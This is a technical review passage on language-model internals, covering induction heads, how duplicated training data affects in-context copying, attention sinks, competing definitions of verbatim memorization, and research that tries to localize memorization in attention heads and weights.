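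1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and adds that token's identity to the current vector. The vector at "urs" now includes the information that "D" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "D", with the added information at every earlier position. The best match is at "urs", so most of the head's attention goes there.
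3. The induction head copies the identity of "urs" into the current vector. This raises the logit of "urs", which is the score that the model converts into a probability.

Once "urs" is in the text, the same steps produce "ley". The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training. The rule needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions. Without the earlier head, the vector at "urs" would hold no information about the token before it. In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, single-layer models never formed induction heads.

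To find induction heads, researchers run a model on random tokens that repeat and compute two scores. For a string of n random tokens shown twice, a head's prefix-matching score is

PM = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − n + 1), with i running from n + 1 to 2n

where α(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j when it processes token i. If n is 4, the fifth token is a repeat of the first, and the score counts how much attention goes from there to the second token, which is the one to copy. The copying score measures the head's output. It is high if the head raises the logit of the token it attends to more than the logits of the other tokens in the string.

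An attention head can score well on prefix matching but badly on copying. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying. On a passage repeated in English, French and German, this head attended to the next word to be translated and, on balance, raised the logit of the correct translation.

Induction heads formed abruptly in these models, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using the context to improve predictions. The team measured this as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, which rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. When they removed the induction heads from small models without MLP layers, almost all of that gain disappeared. They suggested that induction heads might account for most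 in-context learning in large models too, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

### What repeated documents did to copying

Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, pasted 11 times in a row. In the models they tested, 3% of the training tokens came from a small sample, repeated the number of times that did the most damage. Several of these models copied only as well as models a third of their size trained without repeated data. On ordinary held-out text, they did at least as well as models 1.15 times smaller trained without repeated data.

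For prefix matching, the paper gives the loss of effective model size as 32%, 1.47-fold and twofold in different places. The first two are the same average over model sizes, since a model 1.47 times smaller has 68% of the weights. The twofold figure appears without a model size or any mention of an average, so it may describe one of the worst cases. The average is the safer figure, and it is well below the threefold damage to copying. Copying also worsened more than overall loss did at every share of repeated data, while prefix matching did so only at the lower shares, from 3% to about 20%.

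The damage was clearest in two-layer models trained on 50% repeated data. A normal model predicts each new copy of the paragraph better than the last. At the most harmful number of training repeats, these models did not improve at all, however many copies they had already read. The same happened when the team cut the paragraph from 1,463 characters to 125, so context length was not the problem.

The damage is visible in individual predictions. The name "Potters" appears several times in the paragraph, and for its last three appearances a clean one-layer model gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot". The model trained on repeated data gave it less than 4%. Among two-layer models, the clean one gave "ley" a probability of 68% in the made-up word "unDursleyish", while the one trained on repeated data gave it 0.4%.

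One-layer models have no induction heads, so repetition must have damaged a simpler kind of copying in them. These models rely on skip-trigrams, which are rules about particular tokens, such as "if the current token is 'Pot' and 'ters' occurred earlier, predict 'ters' again". The model has to store each rule separately, whereas an induction head applies one rule to all tokens. In one two-layer model, a skip-trigram head seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely.

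These results fit Hernandez and colleagues' hypothesis that memorization uses up capacity, but they don't show how the copying failed. The team measured each head's contribution to the logits but couldn't tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it.

### Why repetition inside a context has the opposite effect

Induction heads form only if copying is useful often enough. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by choosing web text with different amounts of internal repetition. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair of tokens, no induction heads formed. Above that level, more repetition led to stronger heads, though it did not make them appear significantly sooner. The timing depended on batch size and context length.

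The team then trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text in which they could control repetition exactly. They varied two quantities. The frequency f is the share of tokens that are a second occurrence of some token A, after an earlier A followed by B. The reliability r is the probability that B follows again. Induction heads formed when r was above roughly

r = 0.156 · f^−0.378

Copying must be right about 37% of the time if a chance to copy comes up at one token in ten, and about 89% of the time if it comes up at one in a hundred. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. But when Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which each token was independent of the one before, even the highest levels of repetition produced no heads with a high prefix-matching score.

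By this account, a licence that appears once in each of a million files adds almost nothing to f, because f counts only repeats within a context. A shop page with the same button label under forty products adds a lot, and the copying there is highly reliable. The same boilerplate can therefore have either effect, depending on how its copies are spread across documents.

Earlier work on images is consistent with this. According to Aoyama and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained models to label pictures, with some labelled examples in the context. When similar items came in bursts, the models learned to use those examples and relied less on associations stored in their weights. Most ways of encouraging one method weakened the other, but models became good at both when the labels followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare, as with words in natural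 language.

The strongest test in language models comes from Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion weights each on the same 41.7 billion tokens of The Pile. For one model, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the context. The model still read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. This applied to 31.7% of all tokens, so ordinary text evidently offers many chances to copy, partly because tokenizers split words. For example, every recurrence of "Dursley" repeats two pairs, "D" with "urs" and "urs" with "ley".

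After 5,000 training steps, the normal model completed repeated strings of random tokens correctly 93.7% of the time, and the altered model 13.3%. A third model, for which Şahin and colleagues left out the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens they left out, not how many. Of the normal model's 128 heads, 12 reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with only one head in the altered model.

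The altered model still trained on any duplicate documents in its data, because the change affected only repetition within a context. Duplicates are common in The Pile, although a sample of this size would contain fewer complete pairs than the full corpus. Any duplicates in the sample did not keep copying strong once training no longer rewarded copying within a context.

### When repetition across examples helps

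The rule that repetition helps within a context and harms across contexts has exceptions. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a recall task that an induction head can solve. Each sequence listed pairs of tokens, followed by one token from the list, and the model had to give that token's partner. The team added repetition in two ways and tested the models on sequences without the added repetition.

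Repeating the relevant token inside the sequence made the ability emerge up to four times sooner. In a simplified version that they could analyse mathematically, the initial period without progress lasts for a time proportional to

T√d / B

where T is the length of the sequence, d is the number of dimensions in each token's vector and B is the number of times the relevant token appears. At the start of training, a head spreads its attention evenly over the sequence. With B copies of the relevant token, B times as much of that attention already falls in the right place, and the training signal is stronger.

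Repetition across sequences also helped, by a factor of about two. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by using two tokens as the question more often than the others. Frequent examples let the rest of the network learn sooner what to do with the relevant information, which gives the attention a clearer signal. But the benefit is temporary, and too much repetition of either kind led models to strategies that failed on ordinary sequences, such as answering with the most frequent partner in the list.

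This result need not conflict with Hernandez and colleagues' findings, because the two teams repeated different things. In the recall task, only the question recurred. Its answer depended on the pairs in each sequence, so a model could not have stored it in its weights. Hernandez and colleagues repeated entire documents, in which every next token was the same each time, so their models could predict the repeated text perfectly without copying from the context.

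The comparison is also incomplete because neither team varied both kinds of repetition in a language model trained on ordinary text. Hernandez and colleagues suggested testing repeated sentences and paragraphs later. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that researchers studying induction heads often train models only on synthetic tasks.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) studies models with linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention. It reports that training on copying alone made these models better at retrieving information from the context but worse at predicting ordinary text. The team then tried a milder approach, inserting copies of sentences later in the same context while keeping the usual next-token objective.

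### What repeated random tokens can and cannot show

Random tokens make a clean test of copying. The model has never seen the string before, and grammar and subject matter give no clues, so it can only predict the second half by using the first. The *Harry Potter* paragraph is a less clean test, because the opening of such a popular book probably occurs many times on the web. A model might predict some of it from its weights, even on the first copy. Licences would be an even worse test for the same reason.

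The test measures the ability to match and copy in conditions that hardly ever occur in real text. A high score shows that a head can do this, but not how often it does so when a model processes a news article, or how much the model depends on it there. A low copying score doesn't mean a head is inactive, as the translation head shows.

In a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis's team at Redwood Research replaced the attention scores of induction heads in two-layer models with a fixed rule that attended only to the first token and to exact matches of the kind in the Dursley example. The rule recovered about 65% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The simple description therefore leaves out about a quarter of the heads' usefulness, even in these very small models.

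On natural text, the evidence that induction heads matter is clearest at repeated words. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for a paragraph from *Harry Potter* before and after the heads formed. Most of the changes were at tokens that had already appeared in the paragraph. The end of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict, but "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. They present this single passage as an illustration.

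Şahin and colleagues also tested copying on Wikipedia passages, repeated in the same way as the random strings. The altered model's accuracy rose early in training and then fell. Its best accuracy was no higher than its early accuracy on passages it had not seen in the context, so the rise came from getting better at English rather than from copying. They could not have found this with random tokens alone, because knowledge of language doesn't help predict them.

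Their results also weaken the case that induction heads are the source of in-context learning in general. The two models did about equally well on 34 tasks that called for a new answer based on examples in the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing two other countries paired with their capitals. The normal model got 20.6% right and the altered one 19.5%. When the team kept the answer out of the examples, the normal model scored 15.1% and the altered one 22.1%, so some of the normal model's success on the original tasks came from copying answers from the prompt. These main results come from one run per model, although two further runs and a pair of larger models showed similar trends.

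The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens also depended heavily on repeated text. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only positions where copying could not give the right token, the normal model's sudden improvement disappeared, and it did no better than the altered model. The in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues had measured was therefore largely the ability to predict text that had already appeared in the context.

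### Attention sinks and massive activations

In Scherlis's rule, the induction head attends to the first token as well as to matches. Many heads in language models attend to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call a token that collects attention like this an attention sink. Olsson and colleagues put a special start-of-text token before the random string in their prefix-matching test because some heads that match prefixes in real text would otherwise get misleadingly low scores.

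The likely cause is the formula that turns attention scores into shares, called softmax. If s_j is a head's score for token j, the share of attention that token receives is

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

where the sum runs over the current token and all the tokens before it. The shares are always positive and add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. But an induction head has nothing to copy when the current token is new to the context. If it spread its attention evenly, it would add a blurred mixture of the whole context to the current vector. It does less harm by putting nearly all its attention on one token from which it copies almost nothing. The first token suits this purpose because it is the only one that every position in the context can attend to.

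Attention sinks often occur with massive activations, which are single entries in a token's vector that are thousands of times larger than typical ones. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reports them on the first token of the context and, in some models, on the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the input, and they help direct attention to the tokens that have them.

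Boilerplate may not explain why models concentrate attention on the first tokens of a context. Web pages tend to open with menus and notices, and menus are full of line breaks, so a model might have learned that such tokens are safe to ignore. But developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into contexts of equal length, so the first token of a context is often from the middle of a document. The wording at the start also seems to matter little. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao and colleagues (2023) replaced the first four tokens of a long text with line breaks, and the model's predictions were nearly as good. Zucchet and colleagues mention tokens with unusually large vectors in image models as a similar case of concentrated attention, and those models are not trained on boilerplate text.

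Changes to the architecture give more direct evidence. Sun and colleagues trained a small model in which every head had an extra learned slot that could absorb spare attention, and the model did not develop massive activations. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, replaced softmax with a function whose outputs need not add up to 1, and models with up to a billion weights formed no attention sinks.

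Gu and colleagues found that the training data affects which position becomes the sink. Full stops and line breaks are common and carry little meaning, which may be why they sometimes serve as extra sinks. Boilerplate could therefore affect which separators become sinks, though the need for a sink seems to come from softmax. No experiment appears to have compared the same model trained with and without boilerplate.

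## When a model recites text, does it remember it or fill in a pattern?

A model that has stored a repeated document in its weights can recite it without a copy in its context. Researchers look for such text by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest exactly. Most passages that pass this test occur many times in the training data. A few follow a pattern, such as counting upwards, that a model could continue without having seen the passage. The others occur only a few times, and researchers disagree about whether models remember them individually or piece them together from similar text.

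### Definitions of memorization

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* cites The New York Times's 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI as a well-known example of a model reciting text. A 127-page exhibit in the lawsuit showed GPT-4 reproducing large parts of the newspaper's articles when given their opening sentences.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a test for memorization. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token prefix in the training data and the model reproduces it when given that prefix and always picking the most probable next token. Several later studies give the model 32 consecutive tokens from the training data and check whether its next 32 tokens match the original exactly.

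The test needs only one model and its training data, but it can't show why the model succeeded. Any competent model that reads the numbers from 181 to 190 will probably continue with 191. An exact completion doesn't even prove that the text was in the training data, as *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* points out.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, instead compare models that trained on a passage x with models that did not:

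mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is that model's accuracy on the passage x. Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly when given the true tokens before them. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. The score is therefore the average accuracy on x of models trained with x in their data, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it.

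Training a separate pair of models for every passage would be far too expensive, so the team trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 did not. A news report typed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that weren't. Notices about new stock options, which a website produces from a template for one company after another, scored about 0.04.

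### Why the definitions disagree about boilerplate

A licence with a thousand copies is easy to extract but has a counterfactual score near zero, because leaving out one copy leaves the others in. Suppose a passage has 20 copies. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, a model that trained without one of them has a 3/4 chance of missing each of the others, so it misses all 19 with probability

0.75¹⁹ ≈ 0.004

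Nearly all the models in the "without" group have therefore seen the licence. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the counterfactual score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Extraction, by contrast, becomes more likely with more copies.

A numbered list also scores near zero, but this is because a model can continue it without having seen any copy. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model learned the text from other copies or can work it out. Removing every copy of a passage from the training data would separate the two cases, since accuracy should fall on the licence but not on the list. Zhang and colleagues left out random documents without grouping the copies, so their scores can't be used to tell the cases apart.

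Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, look for guessable text without training new models. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that is the usual placeholder name. They therefore compute

P(s | p) / P(s)

where P(s) is the average probability of the continuation s after thousands of random pieces of training text. A high ratio means that s is much more likely after its own prefix than elsewhere. Across 50 passages from Wikipedia, this measure had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual score.

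In the largest models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that looked memorized had ratios too low to count as memorized. The figure was about 40% even for sequences that occur exactly once in The Pile. But the 90% figure is for four-token names, many of which belong to famous people and places. The first test was lenient, since a 50-token continuation passed if the model assigned it a probability above 1 in 10,000. The cut-off for the ratio was the average for phrases known to be easy to predict, and a different cut-off would change the results. The percentages therefore don't carry over to passages that pass the strict 32-token test.

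### How extraction grows with the number of copies

Carlini and colleagues measured extraction in GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on The Pile. A random sample would have contained very few heavily duplicated passages, so they grouped sequences into many narrow ranges by number of copies, up to about 900, and drew 1,000 from each range. They then checked whether a model could produce the last 50 tokens of each sequence when given all the tokens before them.

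Each doubling of the number of copies added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of extractable sequences. Models did recite some text that had only a few copies, but rarely. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. Longer prompts also raised the share, with the largest model completing 33% of sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

To find out how many of the completions were guesses, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Some of those phrases were presumably in its own training data, so 6% may overstate pure guessing. The 40% figure doesn't apply to The Pile as a whole, because the sample contained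 so many duplicates. Using a more representative sample, they estimated that a model with 6 billion weights had memorized at least 1% of The Pile.

Text that people copy often may also be easier to memorize for other reasons. Legal notices, for example, use stock phrases. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) avoided this problem by choosing how often each text was repeated. They took long excerpts from out-of-copyright books and discarded duplicates, along with any that a model trained only on web text already knew. They then divided the rest into 12 groups of similar difficulty and trained a model with 3 billion weights on a mixture of web text and these excerpts, repeating each group a set number of times between 1 and 128.

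Extraction again rose roughly with the logarithm of the repeat count, so repetition itself increases memorization. Still, only about 1% of the 32-token spans tested counted as extractable, meaning that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the span after a 100-token prompt.

The curve was different for a second model trained to fill gaps in text. In this format, part of each document is moved to the end, and the model learns to predict it from the text that came before and after it. The gap was in a different place in each repeat of an excerpt. Extraction was lower at small repeat counts but rose almost linearly with the number of repeats. The logarithmic pattern therefore seems to depend partly on whether every copy presents the same text in the same order.

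### What near-duplicates add

Counting exact copies misses many texts that help a model memorize a passage. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured this by planting artificial 100-token passages in a model's fine-tuning data. They then tried to tell the planted passages from similar ones they had left out, using only the probabilities the model assigned to each passage. They report the results as an AUC, the chance that the test rates a random planted passage as more likely to have been in the training data than a random unplanted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

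One copy gave an AUC of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. Replacing four tokens in nine of the ten copies lowered the AUC only to 0.87. If those four changes were spread evenly through the passage, the copies would normally share no stretch of 50 tokens, so the substring method from Lee and colleagues would miss them.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, turned this into an exchange rate. If n near-duplicates make a passage as familiar as ν exact copies would, then each is worth

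ρ = ν / n

exact copies. In two of the four models they tested, a near-duplicate with 10% of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 and 0.65 of an exact copy. One with half its tokens replaced was still worth between 0.13 and 0.19. Similar meaning mattered much less than shared tokens, and replacing words with ones that fit the sentence helped only slightly more than replacing them with random ones. A translation would therefore probably do little to help a model memorize exact wording, even in the stronger models where Kazdan and colleagues found that translated pages have similar gradients.

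In SlimPajama, a web corpus from which duplicate documents have already been removed, a passage with 1,000 exact duplicates has on average about 3,000 more copies with up to 10% of their tokens changed. If each of these counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, together they are equivalent to another 1,800 exact copies. This assumes that near-duplicates of real passages have the same effect as near-duplicates of planted ones, and that their effects add up. Even so, a study that counts only exact copies could badly underestimate how often a model has seen a passage. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in The Pile also have a near-duplicate that differs by no more than four tokens.

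### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted every sequence that the Pythia models, an open family trained on The Pile, could complete in the 32-token test. They used three categories:

- **Recitation:** the sequence has six or more duplicates.
- **Reconstruction:** the sequence follows a simple template. A program splits the text into pieces and checks whether they repeat at regular intervals or contain numbers that go up in equal steps.
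- **Recollection:** the sequence has five or fewer duplicates and doesn't fit a template.

They chose six because the model's perplexity best distinguished memorized from unmemorized sequences at that number of duplicates. For heavily duplicated text, perplexity hardly distinguished them.

Recitation makes up most of what every model memorized, from 88% in the smallest to about 84% in the largest. The recited prose is largely web boilerplate, liturgy, software licences and other legal text. The recited code is mostly standard parts of web pages, although one list of basic Java commands appears 18,963 times. These models trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile, but the deduplication compared whole documents, so it would have left boilerplate that different documents share.

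Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorized sequences in the model with 70 million weights to 11.34% in the one with 12 billion. The counts published beside these percentages give 13.3% for the larger model, so the growth may be slightly greater than reported. The number of recollected sequences increased about 14-fold, while recited ones increased about fourfold and reconstructed ones less than twofold, so small models could evidently count and repeat almost as well as large ones.

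Prashanth and colleagues also report that reconstruction suddenly increased near the end of the largest model's training, and they suggest that the model had learned more complex templates. The same inconsistency affects this claim, because by the counts, reconstruction's share stayed at about 3%.

They also trained simple statistical models to predict which sequences a language model would memorize. Extra copies beyond five duplicates barely changed the predictions, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that memorization rose steadily up to hundreds of copies. The two results may be compatible, because the predictions also used perplexity, which falls as a model sees more copies and so may have accounted for most of the effect of duplication.

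Recollection is the least secure category because it contains every memorized sequence that the other categories' rules exclude. Many of its examples are legal texts and Bible verses, which exist in many slightly different versions. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the models memorized the small differences between versions. Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that near-duplicates may instead have taught the models most of the wording. In that case, a model might have memorized a sequence with two exact duplicates because it saw hundreds of similar texts.

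### Guessed or recalled

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested whether the model processes text in these categories differently. For a 64-token sequence, each attention head produces a 64-by-64 table of attention weights. They combined the tables from all the heads in a layer and trained small image-recognition networks to predict a sequence's category from the result. These networks should easily identify a category that has its own pattern of attention.

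Dentan and colleagues scored each category by F1, which combines precision (how many of the sequences placed in a category belong there) with recall (how many of the sequences that belong there were found). They judged each set of categories by its lowest F1. Prashanth and colleagues' three categories, plus one for sequences the model had not memorized, had a lowest F1 of 64.7%, for recollection. Dentan and colleagues then tried 53 other sets. The best had a lowest F1 of 89.0% and used only three categories: guessed, recalled and not memorized.

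A memorized sequence counts as guessed if it follows a template or if its second half shares about half its wording with the first half. All others count as recalled, however many duplicates they have. Choosing among three categories is easier than among four, but this explains only part of the difference. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the old categories still score only 53, and the new ones 84.

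The two best sets of categories both ignored duplicate counts. Dentan and colleagues concluded that attention does not differ meaningfully between a random planted string and a software licence duplicated 50 or 1,000 times. They also called memorization from a few copies an illusion, citing Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that most supposed cases had near-duplicates or followed templates that simple rules miss.

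The conclusion about licences is stronger than the evidence. All the sequences came from The Pile, so the experiment included no planted strings, and the team inferred the comparison from how the sets of categories ranked. Some of the other sets come closer to testing it, because they leave out guessed sequences and divide the rest by duplicate count. The lowest F1 was 69.1% when the line was drawn at five duplicates, 64.5% at 50 and 61.5% at 1,000. If attention were the same on both sides of the line, the lowest score could hardly exceed 50%. Attention therefore differs somewhat with duplicate count, though much less clearly than between guessed and recalled text. That difference could also come from the kind of text, since heavily duplicated sequences include more licences and web code.

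The 89.0% figure has a similar problem. Repetitive text produces diagonal stripes in the attention tables because tokens attend to their earlier occurrences. The definition of guessing selects repetitive sequences, so the networks may be detecting repetition in the text rather than a separate way of producing it. The tests also covered only Pythia models and left out the MLP layers, which may store much of the text.

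Three passages show how the schemes differ, assuming the model completes each one exactly. The second and third are examples from Prashanth and colleagues.

| Passage | Counterfactual score | Prashanth and colleagues | Dentan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software licence with thousands of copies | near zero, because other copies remain | recitation | recalled |
| The numbers from 181 to 202, with 2 duplicates | near zero, because a model can count | reconstruction | guessed |
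| A description of Revava, an Israeli settlement, with 2 duplicates | depends on how many similar texts remain | recollection | recalled |

If the list of numbers had six duplicates, it would be classed as recitation instead of reconstruction, even though a model could continue it just as easily. Dentan and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem but puts the licence and the description of Revava in the same category, although the model saw the licence thousands of times more often. The description is also less rare than its count suggests, because Wikipedia describes many Israeli settlements in much the same words. A model that had learned the standard wording would need to remember only the name of the place and a few details. None of the categories covers this mix of remembering and filling in a pattern.

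### Memorization that duplicates do not explain

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) studied what besides duplication makes a passage easy to memorize. They fine-tuned models on a million sequences at a time and tested which sequences the models could continue for 50 tokens from a 50-token prompt. They excluded sequences the model could complete before fine-tuning, and removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the data they used to look for predictors of memorization.

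The remaining memorization was still predictable from measurements of the model before fine-tuning. Using only these, a classifier separated memorized from unmemorized sequences with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.999, depending on the kind of text. In five of the six datasets, the best predictors came from the gradient, including how much a single training step on a sequence lowered its loss. The exception was chatbot conversations, where memorization was also hardest to predict. When the team kept duplicates in, a classifier using only the number of copies and how far a text could be compressed reached an AUC of about 0.95 on those conversations.

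Some memorized sequences had a low loss before fine-tuning, so the model could already predict most of their wording. Others began with a high loss that fell quickly after one step. A third group began with a high loss that fell slowly, and these sequences were the hardest to predict. They may be the best candidates for passages that a model remembers individually, since neither duplicates nor existing knowledge helped it much.

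However, passages used for fine-tuning aren't necessarily new to the model. The Pile includes the collection of old books and the company emails that Borkar and colleagues used, so the Pythia model had probably already been trained on some of those passages. Leaving out the sequences it could already complete perfectly would not remove the ones it had partly memorized.

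## Do the circuits found for memorization store memories or recognise boilerplate?

Researchers have searched language models for the parts that produce memorized text, and some have attributed it to single attention heads. Most of these searches compare passages that a model can reproduce with passages that it can't. The reproducible passages are largely notices, licences and web code, while the others include much more ordinary prose, so a head that merely responds to sign-up notices could be mistaken for a memorization head. Better-controlled experiments show that models store particular passages. But the storage seems to involve many weights, and the attention heads that help reproduce those passages may function in much the same way on text the model has never seen.

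### How a difference in text can look like memory

Suppose a head responds to boilerplate more strongly than to other text, by an amount b, and responds the same way whether or not the model has memorized the passage. If boilerplate makes up a share p of the memorized passages and a share q of the controls, the average difference between the two groups is

b · (p − q)

If p is 80% and q is 10%, the measured difference would be 70% of the head's response to boilerplate, and a researcher might mistake it for a response to memory. A larger sample would only make this misleading difference look more certain.

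The shares can easily differ this much. Borkar and colleagues found memorization rates of 4.6% for a company's emails and 0.015% for web text from FineWeb. If a researcher pooled equal numbers of sequences from the two, the memorized group would contain about 300 emails for every web passage, while the non-memorized group would be split nearly evenly. Borkar and colleagues attribute memorization of emails and chatbot conversations largely to duplicated and templated text.

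Predictability causes a similar problem, because text that a model can recite is by definition very predictable to it. Any internal activity that varies with the model's confidence will therefore differ between text it can recite and text it can't, even if it could have guessed the recited text without memorizing it.

### A head that attends to rare words

The best-known search for memorization circuits is by Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They studied the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million weights and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 100-token passages from The Pile and compared its output with the next 50. The model reproduced all 50 tokens for 442 passages and at most the first ten for 12,422. They excluded the roughly 600 passages in between.

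To reduce boilerplate, the team removed passages containing any of ten words that were unusually common in the sample, including "license", "copyright" and "software", as well as passages in which fewer than half the tokens were unique. Yet all five passages that the paper presents as representative of the memorized group are boilerplate that these filters missed. Two are newsletter sign-up notices from the magazines *Time* and *The Nation*, one is a trademark notice from Major League Baseball, and two are code for the menus of software documentation.

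To find the weights involved, Stoehr and colleagues computed gradients for 50 passages from each group. The gradients for memorized passages were smaller overall but more concentrated in the lower layers. The team then used a single objective that raises the loss on a memorized passage while keeping the model's predictions on the other passages unchanged. The largest gradients were in the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0). This matrix determines what information the head takes from the tokens it attends to.

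The team next measured which tokens this head attends to. They ranked the 50 tokens of each prompt by their frequency in the corpus and added up the attention each rank received when the model generated its first new token. The correlation between attention and frequency was −0.97, so the head attends mostly to rare tokens. In the *Time* notice, these include "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

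The team calculated the correlation over every passage in the collection, and the model had memorized only about 3% of them. The correlation is therefore evidence that the head attends to rare words in text generally, rather than evidence about memory. Attending to rare words helps the model predict almost any text, because they carry a lot of information about its subject.

Another test replaced one token of the prompt at a time with a random one. In one notice, replacing "email" cut the exact match from 50 tokens to 5, although "email" came about 20 tokens before the continuation. But the new continuations were usually fluent text of the same kind. After a change to the *Time* prompt, the model described the newsletter in other words, and after a change to the baseball prompt, it wrote a garbled notice about another organisation's logo. The model seems to have learned both these particular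 notices and the general form of such notices. Rare words may help it reproduce a particular one.

### What changing 0.1% of the weights established

Stoehr and colleagues also tested whether the weights with the largest gradients mattered. They trained three versions of the model for ten steps to stop reciting memorized passages, updating all the weights in one, only the 0.1% with the largest gradients in another, and a random 0.1% in the third. Updating the high-gradient weights reduced recitation the most and disturbed the other passages the least, while updating random weights did not work.

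This shows that a small set of weights strongly affects whether the model recites these passages, and that the team can find those weights using gradients. This result is better evidence than the attention pattern because the team changed the model and observed what happened.

This result doesn't establish that those weights contain the text. A weight has a large gradient if a small change to it would alter the output. Such a weight could help store the words of a notice, or it could help the model recognise that a notice has begun. The test also protected non-memorized passages in general, rather than boilerplate that the model could not recite, so the edit may have made the model worse at all boilerplate. A different method in the same paper, which swaps activations between a normal prompt and an altered one, identified other components.

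To check whether the text was gone, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) repeated this unlearning in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, both with all the weights and with the selected 0.1%. They then varied the prompts by moving their start or end or replacing a word. After unlearning, 22% of the passages were still fully extractable with the original prompts, and 56% with the varied ones. One passage was a notice on California court opinions that begins "NOT TO BE PUBLISHED". The model garbled the notice after unlearning, but recited the rest of it perfectly when the team replaced the first three words with "stay".

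The comparison favours the varied prompts, because the team tried about a thousand of them per passage and counted only the best result, and some of these prompts included up to 20 more tokens of the text. Even so, a model is unlikely to produce 50 correct tokens of a court notice by chance. The edit evidently blocked some ways of retrieving the text but did not erase it.

### Lower layers or upper layers

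Dentan and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that the head is typical of memorization. They found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code, whose strict syntax makes much of a continuation predictable. In their terms, a model can often guess such text instead of recalling it.

To look for guessing and recall separately, the researchers returned to their image-recognition networks, which were trained on attention tables from Pythia models. They traced each correct decision to the parts of the tables that favoured the right category (guessed, recalled or non-memorized) over the other two. For guessed text, these parts were mainly in the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of the largest model, and formed the diagonal stripes typical of repetitive text. For recalled text, they were in the last few layers and just below the diagonal, where each token attends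 to the few tokens before it. Decisions about non-memorized text depended more on the middle layers.

Dentan and colleagues conclude that Stoehr and colleagues found a head in a low layer because so much of the text they used was guessable. They think the upper layers use nearby tokens to fill the gaps between the words that a model has stored.

These results show where attention differs between the categories, which may not be the attention a model relies on. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove or alter any attention to check. For recalled text, memorization also remains confounded with the kind of text. They used equal numbers of passages from each category, but this does not balance the kinds of text, and a legal notice might produce the same short-range attention in a model that had never memorized it.

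### The same text with and without a memory

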